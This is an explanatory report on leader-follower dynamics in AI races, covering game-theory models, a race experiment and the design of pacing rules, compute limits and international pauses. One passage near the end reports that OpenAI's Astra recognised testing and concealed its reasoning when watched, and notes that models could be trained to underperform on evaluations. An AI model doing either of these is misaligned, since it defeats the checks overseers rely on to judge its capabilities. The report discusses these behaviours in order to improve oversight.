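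Safety methods can spread to followers too. Suppose a leader spends two months inventing and testing a safeguard, and a follower copies it in two weeks. If a rule requires both to use the safeguard, the leader loses two months and the follower loses half a month, so the lead shrinks by a month and a half even though both companies have the same protection. A leader that was only one month ahead would fall behind.

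The smaller burden also makes the follower more likely to adopt the safeguard. A leader that cares about the total risk may therefore want to publish its methods even if it loses some of its lead. The AI Futures Project proposes making such publication compulsory. American companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25%, on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. Each company would fund its own research but share the benefits with all its competitors. Having to share would also discourage companies from passing off capabilities work as safety research. Followers would also get any capability improvements the research produced.

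Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that distillation, by contrast, may let followers reproduce a model's core abilities without the corresponding safety measures. A distiller chooses which answers to collect and doesn't need to copy refusals. Some protections, such as checks on who is using a model, aren't in the answers at all, so a follower will have them only if it chooses to build them.

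A follower that copies the leader's safeguards doesn't have to invent them, but it still has to run them. Tests that need a fixed amount of compute can take up a far larger share of a follower's compute than of the leader's. If a set of tests permanently takes up 1% of the leader's compute, the same tests take up 16% of the compute of a follower with a sixteenth as many chips. If compute doubles every 3.25 months, that delays the leader by about a day and a half and the follower by three and a half weeks. Copying therefore saves followers the most on safeguards that are hard to invent but take few resources to run.

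## What race models and experiments predict for leaders and followers

When a leader slows down, its follower may have less to copy, but it may also change its own precautions. It could cut safety for a chance to overtake, or ease its pace and take more care because the leader seems less threatening. The leader has to guess which response to expect before it gives up any of its lead. To predict such responses, researchers use game theory. They write down what each competitor can do and what it gains from every outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change if the others kept theirs.

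Models of AI races conflict on whether the leader or the follower has more reason to cut safety, because they differ in a few assumptions about how the race works.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

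A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. It therefore compares two payoffs:

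- overtaking: just under s − Δ
- staying behind: (1 − e)s

Staying behind is at least as good when (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 gives complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the same payoffs and formula.

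| Lead | Leader's safety if e = 0.25 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

One unit of capability in this model is the amount a team gives up by choosing complete safety. If complete safety would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.2 is a lead of two months. At e = 0.5, the leader accepts four months of delay, twice its lead. It can do so only because the follower accepts two months of delay, so the two finish at the same time, and the model awards ties to the leader.

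But if the follower takes no precautions, the leader can use only its two-month lead for its own, which gives it safety of 0.2. This outcome is also stable, because the leader would fall behind if it took more precautions and the follower has none left to cut. When both teams choose simultaneously, the leader's safety can therefore settle anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, and the formula gives the safest of these outcomes. If the follower sees the leader's precautions before choosing its own, the outcome given by the formula is the only one.

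Halving enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead. Bova and his co-authors study one way to reduce enmity, a windfall clause, under which companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI. Losing is then less bad, because part of the prize goes to causes that the loser also values. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and the companies consider money spent on those causes 20% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and a lead of 0.2 gives safety of 0.72 instead of 0.4.

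Armstrong and his co-authors also find that knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if the teams know each other's capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows any capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is just behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front. For a team that doesn't know either capability, the same cut only slightly improves its chance of winning, and makes its AI more dangerous if it does win. But when enmity is low and capabilities are close together, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

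When capabilities are known, adding teams also raises the risk, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

A leader can also underestimate its lead. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that an actor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which raises the risk. In Armstrong's model with e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Suspicion in Washington that China has a hidden advantage could have this effect even if the advantage doesn't exist.

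### When a follower gambles

In Armstrong's model with known capabilities, the leader always wins, so the follower never builds a dangerous AI itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states that the follower can win. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, it either waits or deploys a version that its knowledge allows, and it may then move up a level. A more capable version is more likely to win. But a state understands the most capable version it can build less well than a simpler one, and deploying that most capable version is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, the technology is safe and sure to work.

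Suppose the leader is at level two and the follower at level one. The follower has no simpler version to fall back on, so it must either take the full risk or wait.

A simplified calculation shows when it takes the risk. Assume that the follower has one chance to act before the leader wins. If it deploys, the race ends at once with probability p, either because it wins or because it causes a disaster, and the probability of a disaster is d. Otherwise the leader wins. If a disaster costs each state 1 and losing costs e, then:

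- expected cost of deploying: d + (1 − p)e
- expected cost of waiting: e

Deploying is better for the follower when p × e > d. In one of the paper's examples, d is 0.11. If p is 0.14, the follower deploys when e is above about 0.79. If p is 0.12, it deploys only when e is above about 0.92, which means it minds losing almost as much as a disaster.

The full model, which also allows the follower to catch up, produces the same pattern. The most dangerous follower hates to lose and is close enough for a gamble to work. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then deploy something equally capable that it understands better. In the same example, this reduces the risk of a disaster on each attempt from 11% to 1%. With moderate enmity or a weaker follower, a tie is instead more dangerous than a gap, because the follower waits while it is behind and deploys only once it has drawn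 level.

A follower's gamble can also make the leader less careful. Stafford and colleagues find that the leader sometimes deploys a riskier version to win before the follower causes a disaster. An observer who saw only the leader's decision might attribute it to ambition rather than fear of what the follower would do.

Better safeguards can make a disaster more likely in this model. When enmity is 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if the risk of disaster on each attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the follower waits, and above 20% there is one in which the leader waits too. Safety research that reduced the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore lead the follower to deploy instead of waiting, raising the overall risk. A larger improvement would still reduce the overall risk. The result complicates the case for helping followers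 copy a leader's safety methods, at least when those methods make a dangerous system only a little safer.

The model is a limited guide to AI companies. In it, knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the states do, so safety work doesn't slow anyone down. The model covers the danger of deploying too early, and is little help in estimating how many months of research a leader can give up. The analysis also concentrates on the equilibrium with the lowest risk, although real states might end up in a riskier one.

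### When slowing down pays

Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing prompted Fudenberg and Koh (2026) to model when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them. Speed is the main choice in their model, which they present in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold marks the highest capability that current safety research can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

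In the paper's "pacing equilibrium", the follower always races. The leader advances to the safety threshold or a chosen distance above it, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Two firms tied at the threshold advance together at speed g.

In this model, the risk depends only on the frontier, so a firm that is behind can race without adding to it. For the same reason, only the leader can reduce the risk by slowing down.

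To see when pacing pays, start with two firms tied at the threshold and four rates:

- α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it races
- β, the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival races
- r, the rate at which it discounts future profits
- λ, the yearly risk of disaster once the frontier is above the threshold, here a constant

If both firms pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and they face no risk. The value of all future profits, measured in years of current profit, is:

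P = 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the risk of disaster reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would:

R = 1 ÷ [r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when P ≥ R, which simplifies to:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. They gain from pacing if the yearly risk they avoid is at least as large.

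If the unit of time in one of the paper's examples is ten years, racing raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. The discount rate is 30%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The cutoff is 0.5 × (20% − 10%) = 5% a year. If the risk is 9%, pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profit and racing is worth 3.4. If the risk is 3%, pacing is still worth 4.0 but racing is worth 4.3, so the firms race. These values only illustrate the method, and nobody has measured them for real AI companies.

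Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed instead of 50%, a risk of 2% a year would be enough.

Firms may race even when both would gain from pacing. Racing is also an equilibrium when the risk lies between the cutoff and a higher one, (1 − g)α, which in the example means between 5% and 10%. Suppose the risk is 9% and the leader, one year ahead, slows to the speed of safety research. The follower keeps racing and draws level in two years. If both firms then pace, the leader's profits are worth 3.7 years of current profit, compared with 3.4 if it had raced from the start. But if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to speed up again, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after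 catching up. Above 10%, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if the follower never does.

A longer lead can make the leader less willing to slow down, the opposite of Armstrong's result. When the risk is constant, the leader either lets the follower catch up, starting at once, or races forever. If the risk is 9% a year, a leader at the safety threshold lets the follower catch up if its lead is shorter than about 2.9 years and otherwise keeps racing. The leader gains from joint pacing only after the follower catches up, and the follower's progress reduces the leader's profits in the meantime, so if the lead is too long, the wait isn't worth it. Every recent estimate of the American lead over China is far below 2.9 years, but the limit depends on the values in the example and would be only about five months if the risk were 6% a year.

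Firms that have already gone too far past the threshold may not pause either. Their existing models remain dangerous during a pause, so the firms still bear the risk while safety research catches up. With a risk of 9%, two tied firms pause only if the wait is shorter than about 15 months. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many years of slowdown, firms like these would not voluntarily slow down for that long.

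Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic and argues that a greater catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system whatever you do, you face the same disaster whether you wait or deploy, so your choice depends only on the prize for being first. As a result, competitors deploy in some cases even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region", and it grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

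Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because in their model a leader can lower the risk by pausing. Tan's argument fits a developer whose rival is so close that it would soon take the same risk anyway. It fits less well if the leader is far enough ahead to delay the danger alone, or if the rival would stop when the leader does. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. That model covers the time before the race starts, while Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating.

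### What hidden capabilities change

Pacing lasts only if each firm expects its rival to notice and respond when it speeds up. A firm that can hide its progress can race while its rival believes both are still pacing. If it races for a year while its rival moves at half speed, it gains a six-month lead. The rival can race once it finds out, but it won't close the gap if both then move at the same speed.

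Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when it comes out. For a given risk of disaster, there is a longest lag at which pacing can survive. With the same values as before, their formula gives:

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
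| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Hidden capabilities matter most when the firms only just prefer pacing. In this example, pacing can last only if the risk is at least 5%. A lag of four months, about as long as Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models, raises that minimum to about 5.4%. This small increase would end the arrangement if the risk were 5.2%. Fudenberg and Koh point out that outside evaluators who reported on a company's internal models would shorten the lag.

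The race model probably understates the problem, because in it a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. A company can use an unreleased system to build the next one, so its hidden lead may grow faster than the formula allows. A dangerous system may also cause harm inside the company before any rival knows it exists.

Armstrong's paper seems to recommend the opposite, since its teams are safest when they know nothing. The two results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. They can use what they know to cut safety, but they can't make a promise, check whether a rival keeps its own, or respond if it doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and adjust. Publishing the size of the gap between rivals may therefore increase the danger in a race with no prospect of cooperation, but firms that are trying to slow down together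 need to see each other's progress.

AI companies can hardly keep their positions in the race secret, because public test scores already show roughly who is ahead. Rivals therefore know enough for a close race to tempt them to cut safety. But they can't see each other's unreleased models, which they would need to do to trust one another.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired online participants and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player one step behind could therefore catch up in two rounds by choosing Unsafe while the other chose Safe.

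Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

At the end of the game, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

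The researchers preregistered two main predictions, that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general willingness to take risks would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which did behave differently from the other two. One of the paper's captions describes less Unsafe play in that group, but the regression results and the discussion indicate more.

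The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after seeing that the predictions had failed. The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards, and relates each decision to the player's position and both players' previous choices. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%.

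This result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it comes from a regression that adjusts for each player's first-round choice. Without that adjustment, the effect is smaller and not significant (p = 0.113).

After other combinations of choices, being ahead had a weaker or opposite effect. The following figures come from the coefficients of the version with the lower p-value:

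| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

One likely reason for the positive figures is that choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, so the leaders include many who got there by taking risks and were inclined to keep taking them. In simpler versions of the regression, which estimate a single effect for all four situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect isn't significant at the 5% level.

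The rival's behaviour predicted a player's choice better than position did. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 84% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). This result held in every version of the main regression that included the rival's behaviour, but it too was exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that such associations don't prove that one choice causes the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

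The experiment only weakly supports the idea that followers, rather than leaders, cut safety. It better supports the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another, whoever is ahead. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the main worry about AI, which is that one competitor's risk-taking could harm others. Players had no reason to hold back for each other's sake, or to hurry to win before the other caused a disaster.

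### Why some followers give up and others try harder

In the 1980s, economists including Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled patent races between unequal firms, in which the first to finish gets the patent and the rest get nothing. A follower in such a race may give up early.

Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and each step towards it costs $30 million. The leader needs two more steps and the follower three. Without a rival, the follower could finish for $90 million and make a profit. But it knows that the leader can finish first for $60 million and has a strong incentive to. Anything the follower spends would be wasted, so it quits, and the leader no longer has to hurry.

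If AI worked like this, a clear lead would be good for safety. The follower would have no reason to cut corners, and the leader could spend months on precautions without losing its lead. Trager describes a similar possibility, in which an actor that learns it is far behind concedes the prize to its opponent, which lowers the risk.

A race that the follower might abandon can still be dangerous before the follower quits. The leader gains a great deal by pulling far enough ahead to make the follower quit, and the follower gains as much by staying close enough to keep competing. Stafford and his co-authors expect the most corner-cutting when the leader's lead is near the size that would make the follower quit, although their model doesn't include this effect.

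Followers have less reason to give up when progress depends partly on luck, because the leader may get stuck while they find a shortcut. They may even have more reason to innovate than the leader. When a leader improves its product, part of the new revenue only replaces what the old product was already earning. A follower has less revenue to replace, so it gains more from the same improvement.

Evidence from the disk drive industry favours this second view. In 1997, the economist Josh Lerner published a study of companies that made disk drives between 1971 and 1988. They competed to fit more data onto a given area of disk, so he could measure who was ahead. He found that firms behind the leader were more likely than the leader to improve their drives.

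Unlike a company in a patent race, a disk drive maker could sell a drive that wasn't the best on the market, and every new generation gave it another chance to lead. AI companies are in a similar position today, and those several months behind the frontier keep releasing new models. A leader that expects these followers to give up will probably be wrong.

But Lerner measured innovation, not safety. A follower can work harder without taking more risk, for example by hiring more engineers or trying a better design. The study therefore supports the assumption that followers keep trying, but it doesn't show whether they cut safety to do so. A race for AI powerful enough to end all further competition would also be more like a patent race than like the disk-drive industry, and followers might then either give up or gamble.

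### Which assumptions decide who cuts safety

Whether the follower or the leader cuts safety depends mostly on how the follower could win and on who can cause a disaster.

| Assumption | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|
| The follower can win only by overtaking, and both know the gap | Cuts safety if its lead is short | Stays behind, but would overtake if the leader took more precautions |
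| The follower can win from behind and hates to lose | May deploy early to end the race | Gambles on a system it barely understands |
| The follower has little chance from behind, or doesn't mind losing much | Waits or deploys a safer version | Waits until it catches up |
| Only the frontier is dangerous, and firms can respond to each other | Slows down if the risk is high enough | Races, without adding to the risk while it is behind |
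| The follower can't win at all | Can afford to be careful | Gives up |

Which row applies depends partly on the danger. If the danger is losing control of the world's most capable system, most of the risk comes from the frontier, so the leader's precautions matter more than the follower's, at least until the follower gets close. If the danger is criminals using AI to attack hospitals or power grids, a follower can enable those attacks by releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards several months after the leader. The assumption that a follower adds no risk is then false, and the reassuring part of Fudenberg and Koh's result no longer holds.

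Enmity is probably higher between states than between companies, because companies have a better chance of regaining a lost lead. In Armstrong's model, if a state minds losing four times as much as a company does, it needs four times the lead to accept the same level of safety. On that assumption, the seven-month American lead over China would allow only as much safety as a 1.75-month lead by one American company over another.

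A follower's choices also depend on how it judges its own chances. A state that expects to catch up has a reason to wait, since it could then compete with a system it understands better. If it believes that export controls or the leader's automated research will soon put the frontier out of reach, it loses that reason and may give up or gamble while it still can. The leader can influence this choice by making defeat less harmful to the follower. *The IAEA Solution* analyses one such arrangement, a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

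## How to write shared rules for competitors in different positions

A developer that accepts a safety cost alone may lose its place to a rival that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes that problem, but because they start from different positions, it can still make one of them lose its lead even if both obey.

Developers A, B and C from the earlier example show how much a rule's wording matters. Without a rule, A reaches a given capability today, B in month one and C in month seven.

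### How the form of a rule changes the gaps

If a rule delays A, B and C by two months each, they arrive in months two, three and nine, and the gaps between them stay the same. If it binds only A and B, A is still one month ahead of B, but C is now five months behind A instead of seven, and four behind B instead of six. C might be a foreign company, or a firm small enough to be exempt.

Under many proposals, a developer's obligations begin when its model reaches some level of capability. Suppose each developer must then stop for two months. A stops at month zero and resumes in month two, B stops in month one and resumes in month three, and C stops in month seven and resumes in month nine. The gaps shrink for a while, since B is level with A from month one until A resumes, but they end up unchanged. If the rule lapses before month seven, C never has to stop and ends up five months behind A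 instead of seven.

A regulator might instead set one restart date for everyone, two months after A reaches the threshold. A then waits two months and B only one, so they resume together and A loses its lead. C reaches the threshold long after that date and doesn't wait. A single date is easy to announce and check, but it is the worst kind of rule for a leader with a close follower.

Slowing all competitors by the same percentage keeps their order but lengthens the time gaps between them. At half speed, B needs two months to cover the distance it used to cover in one, and C needs 14 months instead of seven. A could then pause alone for another six weeks and still be ahead of B, as long as the rule keeps B slow. Once the rule ends, the gaps return to their old length.

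A fixed monetary cost burdens the smallest firm most. Suppose A and B each spend $10 billion a year on compute, C spends $500 million, and audits cost each developer $50 million a year. If they pay for the audits from their compute budgets, A and B each lose 0.5% of their compute and C loses 10%. At 3.25 months per doubling, that delays A and B by less than a day and C by about 15 days.

A permanent ceiling on capability eventually removes every lead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. If A had already reached such a ceiling, B would reach it after one month and C after seven.

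| Form of rule | A ahead of B (months) | A ahead of C | B ahead of C | Who gains ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 7 | 6 | Nobody |
| Two-month delay for all three | 1 | 7 | 6 | Nobody |
| Two-month delay for A and B only | 1 | 5 | 4 | C |
| Two-month hold from each developer's own arrival | 1 | 7 | 6 | Nobody, if the rule lasts until C has paid |
| Common restart two months after A arrives | 0 | 5 | 5 | B and C |
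| Half speed for all three | 2 | 14 | 12 | Nobody, and the gaps shrink back afterwards |
| $50 million a year each | 1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | A and B |
| Permanent ceiling at A's present level | 0 | 0 | 0 | B and C |

### The White House Accord

The main American agreement so far has almost no effect on these gaps. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company promised: internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to make sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

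The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Each signatory pays for its own controls, a small expense for companies of this size. The accord doesn't require signatories to publish the audit results, so a company can't use the audits to confirm that its rivals are keeping their promises.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to explain why such an accord wouldn't slow the race. In the model, three companies in equal positions go through a takeoff that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on capabilities research. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain.

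A company in this race accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With Gan's values, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. A rule that slows all three companies together has a hurdle of 0.25% a month, because no company loses ground to another and the rule reflects the danger to all of them.

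The accord leaves every term in the formula unchanged, so the companies still spend half their compute on capabilities research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three adopt the common research share that is best for them as a group, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If only one adopts it, its rivals cut their own research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance falls only to 57%.

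The accord's audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If each raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall to 54%. The companies would also race harder, putting all their remaining compute into capabilities, which would keep the risk from falling further.

These figures describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The best common rule is a near-total stop, with 0.06% of compute going to research. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but there is far less risk to remove. The three companies also start level and have no foreign rival, so we can't tell from the model whether a leader would accept the rule. For the United States, a more useful figure may be Gan's result for a common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months. That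 rule reduces the risk from 75% to 47%.

Companies that go beyond the accord and agree on a speed limit may run into competition law. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", according to The Indian Express. Legislation would avoid that problem and could bind companies that didn't sign the accord.

### A waiting period as law

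In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress for such legislation. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new, more capable model may help build its successors, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The proposal is still an outline and has not been drafted as a bill. Anthropic may also lengthen its own 14-day waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

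Which developers a waiting period delays depends on which models a new model must outperform to be covered. Anthropic's own rule covers any new model that advances the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker. Suppose a law used the same words, defined "frontier" as the best model in the industry, and made developers wait two months before using a covered model for research. Developer A finishes a model today and may use it in two months. Developer B finishes an equally good model a month from now. B's model doesn't advance the frontier, so B may use it immediately, a month before A may use its own. The law would delay only A, the leader, and A would lose its lead.

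A fairer law would cover every model above a stated capability, whoever trained it, and count the wait from the day each model was finished. B would then have to wait until month three. That capability threshold would need to stay in force long enough for followers to reach it.

Even with that wording, a foreign company could gain from the wait. If A sells its new model to the public straight away, a company the law doesn't cover can use it for AI research before A is allowed to. Delaying the public release for the same two months would prevent this, though A's customers would then have to wait as well. ChinaTalk notes that release delays can accompany limits on development.

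Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, to check compliance. They could see which models a company uses in its research, but they would still have to decide what the research is for. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, so a company could get around the rule by calling a project safety work.

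A rule that depends on a model's measured capability also needs trustworthy tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A company could also deliberately train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks and by checking the company's own work for signs of this.

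Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules aimed at frontier companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself. Le Pogam's objection is strongest against fixed costs, such as the risk assessments and evaluators that Amodei would require alongside the waiting period. The waiting period would not delay a firm well behind the frontier until it reached the threshold, and meanwhile the firm would gain on the leaders.

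Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller firms by charging for evaluations in proportion to compute, or by paying for them with public money. Exempting small firms would be simpler, but it would let C gain two months, as in the third row of the table. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. These two aims can conflict, since a small firm that needs an exemption to compete may also be less careful than the leaders.

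Keeping the field open to new competitors may reduce safety. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four, because each company has more rivals to beat. A rule therefore can't be judged only by how many new competitors it lets in, though this isn't a reason to let incumbents write the law.

### Compute shares and age limits

The AI Futures Project proposes limiting how companies use their chips. In its leading example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a pause, which the group suggests as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

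Under equal percentages, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times as many for research, but the rule sets back a company more if it used to spend a larger share of its compute on research. Suppose one developer spends 40% of its compute on capabilities and another spends 80%. When both go down to 5%, the first gives up three doublings of capabilities compute and the second gives up four. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is roughly 10 months for the first and 13 for the second. Although the rule charges no fee, it also favours established companies, because a company with many customers can reach the 70% easily, while a newcomer may have to leave chips idle.

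Auditors would confirm that the compute listed as customer use serves outsiders. Companies would have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because they could otherwise pay another firm to do their research. Auditors would check the safety share mostly by confirming that companies published the work. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at 5% and raise it once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much progress in capabilities. The government would measure capabilities inside the companies and adjust both shares. Auditors can count chips even if a model behaves differently when tested, which is an advantage over rules that rely on test results.

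The group's alternative to the customer share is its nine-month age limit on the models used for AI research. If each company uses only its own models, A's research model is nine months behind the present frontier, B's is ten months behind, and C's is 16, so A keeps its advantage in research tools. The group also mentions a cap on how capable those models can be. If the cap were set at the frontier of nine months ago, all three companies could use equally capable models, because C has already passed that level. Followers should therefore prefer the cap, while leaders should prefer the age limit.

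Auditors would enforce either version by deciding whether a model's work counted as AI research. Under the age limit, the public would also get new models before their developers could use them for research. The AI Futures Project likes this because society would have more time to respond. But the age limit gives foreign companies the same opening as the waiting period does, for nine months instead of two or three.

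The group answers the objection that followers outside the rule would gain by arguing that the United States can tolerate this for a while. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because followers progress faster when they have a leader to learn from. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. Compute rules suit this plan because the chips remain available and can return to research quickly. The government would have to notice in time that China was catching up, which is hard if Chinese companies keep their best models to themselves.

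Slowing down might leave the United States with a longer lead later. If American companies race to superhuman AI before they can keep spies out, China may get the same capabilities soon afterwards. Developing AI more slowly while urgently improving security could prevent that. This works only if security improves during the delay, so a law should require both the slowdown and the security work.

The AI Futures Project also described a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company posed, and the government might cap it at, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The cap would probably slow the leader most, because its models are the most capable. Unlike a compute share, it would reward a company for choosing a safer design. But it relies on judgement, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit is harder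 to abuse this way because anyone with access to the records can check it. By December 2026, Lifland was recommending limits on research compute over rules that block models until their safety catches up.

### A joint pause with China

The AI Futures Project estimates that rules for American companies can give at most a year or so of extra time, while an international agreement could give years or even decades. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the group's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. The plan includes measures to stop either country, or any other, from cheating, and existing AI could keep spreading through the economy during the pause.

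Both countries would give up progress in a pause, but which one gained ground would depend on the form of the pause. If each country froze at its present level, the United States would keep its lead of about seven months and China would have agreed to stay second. If the agreement set a ceiling at the present American level, China could keep working until it caught up. Both forms limit the world's most capable AI equally, but China would presumably prefer the ceiling and the United States the freeze.

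The freeze is easier to check, because inspectors can treat any large training run as a violation. Under a ceiling, they would have to work out whether each run was permitted catching up or forbidden progress. A compromise could let China advance part of the way, so it would gain something by signing and the United States would keep some of its lead.

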